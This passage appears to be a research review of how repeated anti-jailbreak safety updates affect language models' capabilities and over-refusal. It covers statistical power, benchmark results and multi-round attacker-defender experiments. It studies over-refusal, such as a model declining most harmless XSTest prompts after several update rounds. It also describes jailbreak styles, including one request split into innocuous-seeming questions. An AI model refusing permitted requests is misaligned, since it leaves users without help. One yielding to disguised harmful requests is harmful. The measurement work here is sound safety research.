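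Suppose the score falls from 80% to 79%, so δ is 0.01. If each version answers its own random sample of prompts, V is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.326, and the developer needs about 25,600 prompts per version. If both versions answer the same prompts and 5% of the outcomes differ, V is 0.05 − 0.01², or 0.0499. The developer then needs only about 3,900 prompts, because those that both versions get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard tool for this comparison. The test uses only the prompts on which the versions disagree, here the 117 negative flips and the 78 improvements.

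Pairing saves fewer prompts when more outcomes change. If 20% of outcomes differ, detecting the same 1-point drop takes about 15,700 prompts. Some of these differences can come from randomness in the answers. Kaplan cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, in which an unchanged version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again.

Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are) to remove the randomness, because that changes the behaviour under test.

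Many popular benchmarks are too small to detect the losses discussed here. The table below applies the formula to four of them. It assumes a starting score of about 80% and, for the paired comparison, that 5% of outcomes differ.

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest detectable drop, different prompts | Smallest detectable drop, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 164 | 12.4 points | 4.9 points |
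| MBPP (code) | 500 | 7.1 points | 2.8 points |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.4 points | 1.7 points |
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | 2.2 points | 0.9 points |

Safety tests can be even smaller. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, so a finding of "no change" on such a set does not rule out a serious weakening of safety.

Related prompts provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If the developer generates 40 variants of one proofreading attack, the model will probably resist nearly all of them or hardly any. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the margin of error on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question, written by another language model, and counted each group of six as one unit.

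With many tests, some will show a "significant" drop by chance. If nothing has changed and the developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied a stricter threshold to a public ranking of nine models by MMLU accuracy and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

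A release rule also has to guard against the opposite mistake, because a test that finds no significant drop may have been too small to detect one. Kaplan therefore reports an equivalence bound, the largest change still consistent with the data. A cautious release rule would require this bound to lie within the tolerance, so that an update with too little test data fails. If an update causes no loss and 5% of outcomes change at random, a paired test needs about 3,100 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that any drop is smaller than 1 percentage point.

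Comparing the updated model with the original also makes slow losses easier to detect. A half-point drop in one month takes about 15,700 paired prompts to detect. After a year of such drops, the total loss is 6 points, which could be detected with about 320 paired prompts even if 15% of outcomes had changed.

An average can also hide how failures are distributed. If each of 100 harmful prompts has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the attack success rate is 1%. It is also 1% if one prompt always works and the other 99 never do, but then an attacker who finds that prompt needs only one attempt. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate probability for each prompt and reports figures such as the worst case, or the number of prompts that pass at least 95% of the time. The method makes more attempts on the prompts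 whose results are least certain. On two tests of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), it needed over 40% fewer attempts than a method that spread them evenly. It saved little on a set of harmful prompts, because the model treated nearly all of them the same way.

### Averages, reused prompts and judges

A sufficiently large test can still mislead if many scores are combined in one average, because gains in one area can cancel losses in another. This happened in a two-round experiment in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which a later section describes. Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 33.9% for their Qwen model after refusal training, although its scores for instruction following and factual recall fell. They warn readers to check the individual scores. In Kaplan's preliminary run covering seven kinds of unwanted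 behaviour, the overall score did not change, but two of the seven changed clearly.

Test prompts lose their value once a developer trains on them. Wang and colleagues reasonably put XSTest into their training data to prevent over-refusal, but a good XSTest score afterwards could reflect memorised prompts. Continual updating can create the same problem gradually, because developers add each fixed attack to the regression suite, and its prompts are then convenient to replay in the next update. A developer could avoid this by setting aside whole types of disguise for testing, such as every request that claims to be a translation. A random split would leave near copies of the test prompts in the training data.

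Automatic judges introduce errors of their own. Developers use a language model to decide whether an answer is a refusal, or which of two essays is better, because people cannot read tens of thousands of answers per update. If the judge changes between two tests, the score can change even though the model being tested has not. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that newer versions of language models that grade search results got some results wrong that older versions had graded correctly. Developers should keep the judge fixed, and when it has to change, they should regrade the saved answers from earlier versions of the model with the new judge.

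A fixed judge can be useful even if it is imperfect. Kaplan points out that a bias affecting the old and new versions equally cancels out when their scores are subtracted, unless the versions differ only in ways the judge cannot detect. In his tests, the judge matched human or AI reviewers on 71 of 72 decisions about whether a model had refused, and it caused only 2–16% of the variability in the comparisons. Adding questions would have improved his measurements more than using a better judge.

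The judge's instructions also matter. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tells GPT-5.1 that the user's request is harmless and asks whether the model denied it without good reason. This keeps the judge from excusing a refusal because the prompt sounds alarming, but it also means the judge will not catch a harmful prompt included in the set by mistake. A yes-or-no verdict can also miss an answer that helps with only half the request, or one that helps but adds three paragraphs of warnings.

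### Benchmarks and live use

Benchmarks can miss a loss because users' requests differ from benchmark prompts. Requests may come in the middle of a long conversation, in a language the benchmark lacks, or from a program that expects an exact format. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial of coding tasks across versions of Anthropic's Claude models. One version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in unrequested data. Either change could break software that depends on the model, and a general score for correctness may not reveal it. A database function from one model passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change to the service may have caused this, but ordinary randomness could also explain it, so a null test is useful.

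Whether damage shows up can also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer on one set of safety questions 30 percentage points less often than that copy. This damage came from harmful data, and a safety update may not have the same effect. But some services switch reasoning off to save time or money, so a developer should test both settings.

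Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Kaplan found no less drift on his most test-like questions than on the others, though he could not rule out an effect. He also cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat prompts made a model look safe in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

A small rise in over-refusal can affect many requests and still be hard to detect. If a service handles 10 million harmless requests a day and an update raises the refusal rate by 0.2 percentage points, it wrongly refuses 20,000 more requests every day. A test on 1,000 ordinary prompts would show about two extra refusals, which is easy to dismiss as chance. If neither version refuses any prompt in a random sample of ordinary prompts, the sample must contain about 1,500 prompts for the developer to be 95% confident that the rise is below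 0.2 points. If the old version already refuses 1% of ordinary requests, detecting a rise to 1.2% takes about 43,000 prompts per version when each version is tested on a different sample.

Live traffic can supply those numbers. Sending 1% of the requests in this example to the new version gives it 100,000 a day, enough to compare its refusal rate with that of a similar sample from the old version. A version that blocks more attacks should refuse more requests, so a higher rate does not show whether the refusals were right. Somebody still has to read a sample of the new refusals and count how many were responses to harmless questions.

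## What does a single safety update cost?

Mou et al. and Sun et al. each trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once on safety data, then compared the updated models with the originals. In both experiments the models became much harder to attack, but Llama's MMLU score fell by 45 points in one and by only one point in the other.

### Refusal training on safety data alone

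Mou and colleagues used about 4,000 prompts covering 15 types of jailbreak, with safe answers written by GPT-4. They also trained Mistral-7B and a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives scores before and after the update. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreak prompts, and MT-Bench is 80 conversations that GPT-4o grades out of 10.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
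|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (WildJailbreak) | 40.1 → 0.1 | 18.3 → 0.1 | 56.7 → 0.0 | 29.6 → 0.1 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 7.7 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 6.1 | 6.6 → 3.1 | 8.2 → 7.1 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 70.4 → 67.2 | 54.5 → 9.3 | 56.8 → 6.3 | 75.5 → 45.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 71.2 → 60.4 | 45.8 → 32.6 | 10.0 → 0.4 | 74.8 → 59.4 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 80.9 → 79.7 | 68.6 → 66.3 | 40.2 → 39.0 | 81.2 → 71.6 |

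Every model got worse at conversation and mathematics. The smaller Qwen model solved 54 fewer of the 500 maths problems, too many to be due to chance. The larger Qwen model's MMLU score fell ten times as much as the smaller one's, so being larger did not protect it here.

After the update, Mistral could hardly answer a maths problem or a multiple-choice question, but it wrote working programs almost as often as before. If the update had damaged its abilities in general, its coding should have got worse too, so the pattern fits the refusal shortcut better than interference.

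### Why the two papers disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Mou and colleagues ask the model for the letter of the right option and give credit only if the answer starts with that letter. An answer that begins "The correct answer is B" would score nothing, even if B is right. This probably explains why the original Llama model scored 54.5 in their test and 71.1 in Sun and colleagues' test.

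It would also explain why Llama's MMLU score rose to 63.4, nine points above the original model's, when Mou and colleagues mixed 12,000 general examples into the update. The examples came from OpenOrca, a collection built on standard language tasks. They are more likely to have taught the model to put the answer letter first than to have taught it law or chemistry.

Their DPO experiment supports the same conclusion. After DPO on safety data alone, Llama's MMLU score fell to 11.8, but its maths score stayed at 45.8 and its conversation score barely changed. This could not have happened if the model had lost most of its knowledge. In one example, the DPO-trained model answers a multiple-choice question wrongly and also ignores the required format. Much of the MMLU collapse therefore seems to consist of refusals and badly formatted answers, which would still be failures for a customer whose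 software reads the first letter of each answer.

The training data differed too. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions rather than jailbreak templates, with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. Jailbreaks often include detailed instructions about how to answer, so a model trained to refuse them might become more likely to refuse any prompt that specifies an answer format. The MMLU and maths prompts did this, while the coding prompts only asked the model to complete a program. This explanation is a guess, since neither paper swapped the datasets to test it.

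Both groups used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and went through the safety data three times for refusal training and once for DPO. They may still have taken different numbers of steps. Sun and colleagues processed 128 examples per step, which gives about 235 steps of refusal training. Mou and colleagues do not report their batch size. Smaller batches would have meant more steps, which could have done more damage.

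### What suffers when MMLU does not

Sun and colleagues tested refusal training, DPO, and one after the other. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, so higher is better in every row.

| Model and test | Original | Refusal training | DPO | Both in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: StrongReject | 56.6 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| Llama: MMLU | 71.1 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 69.0 |
| Llama: instruction following (IFEval) | 67.3 | 57.1 | 41.2 | 43.3 |
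| Llama: factual recall (SimpleQA) | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen: StrongReject | 44.8 | 90.5 | 63.6 | 95.5 |
| Qwen: MMLU | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| Qwen: instruction following (IFEval) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Qwen: factual recall (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The MMLU losses after refusal training may be noise. All the MMLU scores in the paper are multiples of 1/1,400, so the test probably had 1,400 questions. If 5% of outcomes changed between versions, a test of that size could reliably detect only drops of about 1.7 points or more. The loss in instruction following is much clearer, since the updated Llama model satisfied 55 fewer of IFEval's 541 prompts. Refusal training did not lower either model's score on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

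Together, the two papers suggest that an update does the least damage when the model only has to pick an option, provided the scoring is lenient about format. It does more damage when the model has to write its own reply, as when it recalls a fact unaided, keeps to a word limit or works through a maths problem, though code is a partial exception.

Neither paper measures over-refusal properly. Sun and colleagues score XSTest only on its unsafe prompts, and none of their other nine tests uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Mou and colleagues noticed refusals but did not count them. Some of the lost points on IFEval and SimpleQA could therefore be due to refusals.

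### DPO and larger models

DPO often harms general abilities less than refusal training does, but not always. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, DPO on safety data alone lowered Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score by about five points instead of eleven, though the attack success rate on WildJailbreak stayed at 16%. The same method cut Mistral's MMLU score to 0.2 and halved its coding score. Sun and colleagues found that DPO damaged Llama's instruction following far more than refusal training did.

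Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, applied DPO to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. They collected 2,949 dangerous questions, disguised them in 20 ways and kept the prompts that each model answered unsafely. They then trained each model to prefer a safe answer from an unrelated model over the unsafe one. Attack success rates on topics and attack styles absent from training fell by 10% to 30%, mostly within the first 2,000 training examples.

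Multiple-choice scores stayed level for all four models. Three of them also refused OR-Bench's harmless prompts at roughly the same rate as before, but Llama-3.1-70B refused more than 20% of these prompts after nearly 4,000 training examples. Its answers to open-ended questions also overlapped much less with the reference answers. A change in style can reduce overlap, but the rise in refusals is a likely cause. Qwen2.5-72B, trained at the same learning rate, showed neither problem.

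The same weakness appeared in a smaller model trained on more data. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the full set and 70% of its hardest prompts, while Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate hardly changed even with 100,000. These rates are based on keywords such as "I apologize", so they also count some answers that apologise and then help. Such miscounting is too small to explain the gap between the model families, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues could not explain it from what the two developers have published. An update that was harmless for one model may therefore not be harmless for another.

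### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and safety training can disrupt that working. *Safety Tax* (2025) reported that refusal training lowered the accuracy of two such models by about 15 points each. A second safety dataset in the same paper did less harm to reasoning but was less effective at restoring safety.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three safety datasets on one 7-billion-parameter model, s1.1-7B, keeping all other settings the same. The model's average safety score rose from 38 to at least 98 with every dataset. Its MATH-500 score fell from 81.4 to 10.2 with the dataset of short, fixed refusals, to 20.0 with structured assessments of harm, and to 54.3 with longer reasoning based on a written safety policy.

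Xie and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times that of Mou and colleagues, which made the training harsher but cannot explain the differences between the datasets. They suspected that the safe answers, written by other models or by people, were too unlike what this model would write, so they had it put the reasoning and answers into its own words before training on them. When a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they used the original text instead. With this change, MATH-500 scores after training rose to between 59.0 and 65.6, while average safety changed little. The method uses no ordinary data, but the model still scores 16 to 22 points lower in mathematics than it did before the training.

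Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples could make this model refuse harmful requests effectively, whereas Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend thousands. This may be because triggering a refusal the model has already learned takes much less training than getting it to recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises. An update that needs only ten examples would presumably do less harm to general behaviour, but most updates respond to new disguises and so may need many more.

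### What replay restores

The standard remedy is replay. Mou and colleagues added 12,000 ordinary examples, three for each jailbreak prompt. Sun and colleagues added 10,000 examples from the general preference dataset UltraFeedback, one for each safety example. The table compares refusal training with and without replay. Higher scores are better throughout, and "resisted" means the attack failed.

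| Test | Original | Safety data only | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues, Qwen: WildJailbreak resisted | 60.0 | 99.95 | 83.8 |
| Qwen: MATH-500 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Llama: WildJailbreak resisted | 81.7 | 99.95 | 84.7 |
| Llama: MATH-500 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 42.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen: StrongReject | 44.8 | 90.5 | 70.4 |
| Qwen: IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen: SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
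| Llama: StrongReject | 56.6 | 97.3 | 71.4 |
| Llama: IFEval | 67.3 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| Llama: SimpleQA | 1.9 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

Replay restored factual recall in both models and most of Llama's mathematics score, but Qwen solved only five more mathematics problems out of 500. Llama followed instructions correctly on only eight more prompts, and Qwen on 21 fewer. Qwen's GPQA score, which plain refusal training had not affected, fell from 34.2 to 23.6 with replay. The ordinary examples used in replay are also new training data, usually written in another model's style, and they can cause losses of their own.

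### How much safety it dilutes

Replay also undid much of the safety gain. On WildJailbreak, the update without replay cut Llama's attack success rate from 18.3% to nearly zero, while the update with replay cut it by three points. Sun and colleagues also tested toxic messages from real conversations. Llama refused 15.8% of them originally, 50.0% after refusal training and 14.4% after refusal training with replay. After DPO with replay, Llama's StrongReject score was 57.3, less than a point above the original.

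Replay diluted the safety training much less on some attacks. On SG-Bench, a set of jailbreaks built from six known techniques, Qwen's attack success rate in Mou and colleagues' test still fell from 36.6% to 2.3% with replay. A developer who tested only on attacks of that kind would conclude that replay barely weakened the safety training.

The lengths of the examples may explain some of the loss. Plain refusal training in Sun and colleagues' set-up took 4.0 million tokens, and replay raised this to 25.2 million. There were equal numbers of refusal and ordinary examples, so the ordinary ones must have been about five times as long on average, and they supplied 84% of the tokens. Training programs commonly average the error over tokens, which would give a short refusal much less weight than a long, helpful answer. Counting examples alone therefore understates how far a mixture leans towards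 ordinary data.

The extra tokens lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes, but neither time is a serious obstacle. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put the cost of their largest main runs at about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones. Finding a good mixture costs more, because a model has to be trained and tested for each candidate. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) combined three amounts of safety data with five amounts of harmless look-alikes, and settled on 1,200 of each. The same numbers may not suit another model or the next attack.

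### Which ordinary examples to use

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that adding some safety examples when first teaching a model to follow instructions did not harm its general ability, but adding too many made it refuse safe requests that resembled unsafe ones. The choice of ordinary examples also matters.

Mou and colleagues compared three data sources. LIMA, a small set of carefully written answers, gave the largest safety gain and the largest loss in general performance, while OpenOrca gave the smallest of both. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, because LIMA has only about 1,000 examples and the researchers drew 10,000 from each of the other sources.

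The experiment by Xue and colleagues is more informative because a smaller dataset did better. Replacing about 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless prompts derived from the attacks cut refusals of everyday requests in the Koala test set from 57.2% to 21.1%, and refusals of OR-Bench's hardest prompts from 99.9% to 59.2%. Safety was modestly worse, with an attack success rate on one set of harmful requests of 8.0% instead of 1.4%, compared with 85.7% before the update. But the original model had refused only 5.0% and 16.8% of those two sets of harmless prompts, so even well-chosen data left considerable over-refusal.

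The harmless prompts worked because they were close to the attacks. When Xue and colleagues replaced them with looser paraphrases, refusals on Koala rose again, to between 54% and 61%, and attacks succeeded slightly less often. In the hypothetical proofreading case, the developer would do better with a few hundred half-finished but harmless guides to proofread than with thousands of general questions.

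Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, by contrast, advise against mixing in any ordinary data. In their tests, every mixture that included general preference data left the model less safe than training on harmful prompts alone. But those tests counted only successful attacks, not over-refusal, which their Llama-3.1-70B developed and which ordinary data might have reduced.

### From one update to the next

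The two-stage runs in Sun and colleagues' table suggest that multiplying the loss from one update by the number of planned updates could overestimate or underestimate the total loss. For Llama, refusal training alone lowered instruction following by 10 points and DPO alone lowered it by 26, but the two in sequence lowered it by 24. For Qwen, the separate losses were 7 points and 1 point, and the combined loss was 12. These are single runs without error bars, and both stages used the same harmful prompts, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when each update targets a new attack.

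A second update also starts from a different model. After one round of refusal training, Mou and colleagues' models gave almost no unsafe answers to the test attacks. If they also resisted the next attack, a second update would have little error to correct and might change the weights less. If the next attack succeeded, the second update would start from a model already inclined to refuse harmless requests.

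A safety update can also weaken refusals the model already had. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, Llama became much more resistant to jailbreaks, but after refusal training it refused 166 of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, down from 177. After DPO, its refusals of questions built on stereotypes fell from 89.9% to 70.3%. The experiment covered only one round of updating, so it doesn't show whether another round would repair these losses or make them worse.

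Replay also becomes harder to manage as attacks accumulate, because the right mixture changes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes this in the development of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. Its developers raised the number of harmful starting prompts from 50 to 465 but left the number of general examples unchanged, and the general share of the training data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, though they measured it on only 34 prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A developer who adds every new attack to the training data without enlarging the replay set will shift the balance in the same direction each time.

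## Do the losses add up over repeated updates?

Losses can add up over repeated updates, but the rate varies among the few experiments that run more than one round. In the longest sequence with published scores for every round, a model answered 84% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones before training and 31% after five rounds of training on fresh attacks. Its MMLU score fell by less than one point. Two shorter experiments found modest or uneven losses on ordinary tests, but neither reported over-refusal. The experiments also differ in whether each update starts from the previous version or from the original model, which affects how to interpret their results.

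### An attacker and a defender in turn

Wang and colleagues set two models against each other. The defender started as RR, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened by disrupting the internal states that lead to harmful answers. The attacker was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. Before the contest, GPT-4o summarised the jailbreak strategies in ten research papers for the attacker to use.

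In each round, the attacker first received 4,000 harmful goals, such as streaming films illegally, and wrote eight prompts for each. Two other models judged the defender's answers. The researchers then asked the attacker to analyse its failures and try again, stopping after five passes or once it had succeeded on 95% of the goals. They also fine-tuned it on its successes.

Next, the researchers trained the defender to refuse every prompt that had worked so far, using refusals written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They added the XSTest prompts and 20,000 ordinary dialogues from UltraChat, a public collection, to the training data. To reduce forgetting, they started each new defender from the original RR checkpoint rather than from the previous defender.

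They tested the result on 100 goals kept out of training, again with eight prompts each, and counted a goal as broken if any of the eight worked. In the first round, the attacker's success rate rose from 55% to 73%, and retraining the defender cut it to 4%. In the second round, the rate rose to 9%, and retraining lowered it to 7%. The last drop was only two goals, so it could be chance.

The second retraining did help against a published attack that was absent from the training data. The attack, which combines a jailbreak template with a suffix found by random search, succeeded every time against RR, 96% of the time against the first retrained defender and 38% of the time against the second.

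### What the eleven-test average hides

Wang and colleagues report that general performance held steady, and the average of their eleven tests supports them. The individual scores are less reassuring.

| Test | Original (RR) | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| MBPP (code) | 57.2 | 51.2 | 50.6 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 60.1 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
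| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.7 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 52.9 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.6 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Winogrande (reasoning) | 71.7 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 81.3 | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| OpenbookQA (common knowledge) | 34.0 | 35.2 | 35.0 |
| TOXIGEN (spotting hate speech) | 41.7 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 28.7 | 38.4 | 42.7 |
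| Average of all eleven | 56.2 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Average without the last two tests | 60.9 | 58.7 | 58.3 |

Scores on mathematics, code (MBPP) and instruction following each fell by six or seven points. Gains of 11 points on TOXIGEN and 14 on HumanEval cancelled these losses in the average. Leaving out those two tests is selective, since they rose the most, but there are reasons to discount both. TOXIGEN tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements, a skill that safety training could teach directly, so the gain there is weak evidence about how the model handles ordinary inputs.

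The second defender solved 23 more of HumanEval's 164 problems than RR did but 33 fewer of MBPP's 500, which is odd because both benchmarks test short Python programs. A real change in programming skill should have moved both scores in the same direction. Both scores may depend heavily on how a model lays out its code. LAT, another hardened version of the same Llama model, scored 28.7 on HumanEval and only 3.8 on MBPP, a gap that ability alone can hardly explain.

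Most of the loss came in the first round. The defender answered 79 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly after that round, and another 13 fewer after the second. Instruction following fell six points and then stayed level. The second-round drops on GSM8K and MBPP are too small to distinguish from chance on tests of that size.

The level scores don't show that later updates cause almost no loss, because both defenders started from RR. The second defender was made by a single update on a larger set of attacks, not by updating the first defender again. The scores suggest only that adding the second round's attacks hardly increased the loss from a single update. The second round also probably added far fewer attacks than the first, because the first defender already blocked most of what the attacker could produce.

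None of the eleven tests measures over-refusal, and the successful attacks in the second round give a reason to worry about it. Role-play and fictional scenarios made up about a quarter of the strategies that worked on RR, but under 5% of those that worked on the first retrained defender. Neutral technical language and indirect or hypothetical questions replaced them, each making up a little under a quarter of the total. One successful prompt, whose goal was to contaminate a relative's drink, consisted of four short questions about the acidity and density of urine, the taste of beer and the mixing of liquids.

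As a model learns to refuse obviously disguised attacks, the attacks that still work look more like ordinary requests, such as those a brewer or a chemistry student might make. Training the model to refuse these attacks should make it refuse more ordinary requests too. If so, over-refusal could grow with each update while scores in mathematics and code stay level.

### Three groups of jailbreaks

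Mou and colleagues ran a simpler test of repeated updates. They divided their 15 jailbreak types into three groups and added one group at each step. One series of updates used DPO on all the weights, with safety data only. The other used refusal training with LoRA. The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, where lower is better, and scores on two general tests, where higher is better.

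| Model and method | Test | Original | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on all weights | Attack success rate | 18.3 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| | MMLU | 54.5 | 53.3 | 52.9 | 44.7 |
| | MATH-500 | 45.8 | 46.4 | 45.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA refusal training | Attack success rate | 18.3 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| | MMLU | 54.5 | 54.1 | 53.5 | 53.7 |
| | MATH-500 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 | 45.8 |
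| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO on all weights | Attack success rate | 40.1 | 33.5 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| | MMLU | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 69.8 |
| | MATH-500 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA refusal training | Attack success rate | 40.1 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 14.6 |
| | MMLU | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 69.8 |
| | MATH-500 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 70.2 |

Three of the four series show almost no loss. In the other, Llama's MMLU score under DPO fell by 1.2 points in the first update, 0.4 in the second and 8.2 in the third. The third drop is about 1,150 of the 14,042 questions, far too many to be chance, and a developer could not have predicted it from the first two.

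As in the single update, much of the drop probably comes from refusals and answers that don't begin with the option letter. The model probably didn't lose that much knowledge in one step, since its mathematics score rose slightly and its coding score barely moved.

This kind of failure can also turn a gradual change into a sudden one. Suppose the chance that the model opens its answer with a letter is 90% after the first update, 70% after the second and 40% after the third, while a sentence becomes more likely each time. The letter is still the most likely opening after the second update but not after the third. A model that usually picks its most likely token would then switch format on many questions at once. Comparing the probabilities of successive versions might have revealed the drift earlier.

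Mou and colleagues ran the three groups in only one order, so the collapse could have come from the particular jailbreaks in the last group rather than the number of updates. Running the groups in a different order would help separate these explanations.

The three steps did less damage than one large update. DPO on all 15 types at once, which had cut Llama's MMLU score to 11.8, also blocked more attacks, so it may simply have changed the model more. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 6.5% of the time after that single update and 8.7% after the three steps. With LoRA refusal training, Llama's MMLU score was almost the same either way, at 53.5 for training at once and 53.7 for training in steps.

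The LoRA and DPO series differ in both the training method and the weights that training can change, so the contrast between them doesn't show that LoRA itself is better. The repeated test also leaves out refusal training on all the weights, which did the most damage to Llama in a single update. The attacks came from a fixed public dataset, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would adapt to each new version.

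### Five rounds of fresh attacks

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, ran longer sequences with attacks that did adapt. They put Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct through five rounds and Llama-3-8B-Instruct through ten. Each round started from the previous round's model, so weight changes could accumulate. In each round, several automated methods made about 228,000 attack attempts against the current model, and the successful attempts became training data.

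Many jailbreaks disguise a request that the model would refuse if asked plainly, and the method relies on this. At the start of a round, the researchers freeze a copy of the model and give it the plain request. The model in training answers the disguised version. If that answer is harmful, training pulls the model's probabilities for each next token towards those of the frozen copy. The model should then respond to the disguised request as it already does to the plain one.

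To protect general behaviour, each training step also includes eight ordinary prompts. On these prompts, training keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the frozen copy. Akhondzadeh and colleagues call this a benign anchor.

The table shows Qwen's results. The first row gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of thousands of attack attempts succeeded. The researchers did not run the full set of attacks after rounds two and four.

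| Measure (%) | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests broken | 100 | 90 | – | 22 | – | 14 |
| MMLU | 78.9 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.4 | 59.4 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 84.0 | 70.0 | 40.0 | 25.6 | 33.6 | 31.2 |

The multiple-choice scores barely fell over the updates, but the model answered only 78 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts afterwards, down from 210. Its refusal rate rose from 8% to 68% on prompts that use a word such as "kill" in a harmless sense, and from 0% to 92% on prompts that ask for a definition.

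Nearly all of these refusals were indirect. In one case, the model called stopping a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands to do it. The 31% figure therefore understates how often a user would get a useful answer, though Akhondzadeh and colleagues count such answers as failures.

The share of prompts the model answered fell unevenly, by 14 points, then 30, then 14, before partly recovering. Multiplying the first round's loss by the number of rounds would have predicted a figure of 42% after three rounds, when it was actually 26%, and 14% after five, when it was 31%.

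The levelling-off after the third round may not predict the effects of long-term updating, because the training was running out of successful attacks to learn from. By the last round, attacks still worked on only a few of the 100 harmful requests used for training, and only one of 180 answers sampled during that round's training triggered the safety part of the method. A deployed model faces people who invent new kinds of attack, so its later updates might not shrink in this way.

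Llama showed a similar pattern even though half of the ordinary prompts in its anchor were harmless look-alikes. It answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts at the start, 73% after one round and 44% after seven, while its MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 63.3. Akhondzadeh and colleagues chose to report round seven because it had the lowest attack success rate among the rounds they fully tested, a criterion that doesn't consider helpfulness.

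The anchor also has a weakness when a developer uses it repeatedly, because its target is the model from the start of the current round, not the original. In round three, it was holding Qwen close to a version that already refused most harmless look-alikes, which is the bio-creep problem again. The moving target may not explain much of Qwen's loss, since the anchor prompts were general dialogues and probably included few look-alikes. Taking the anchor's targets from the original model would test whether it contributed.

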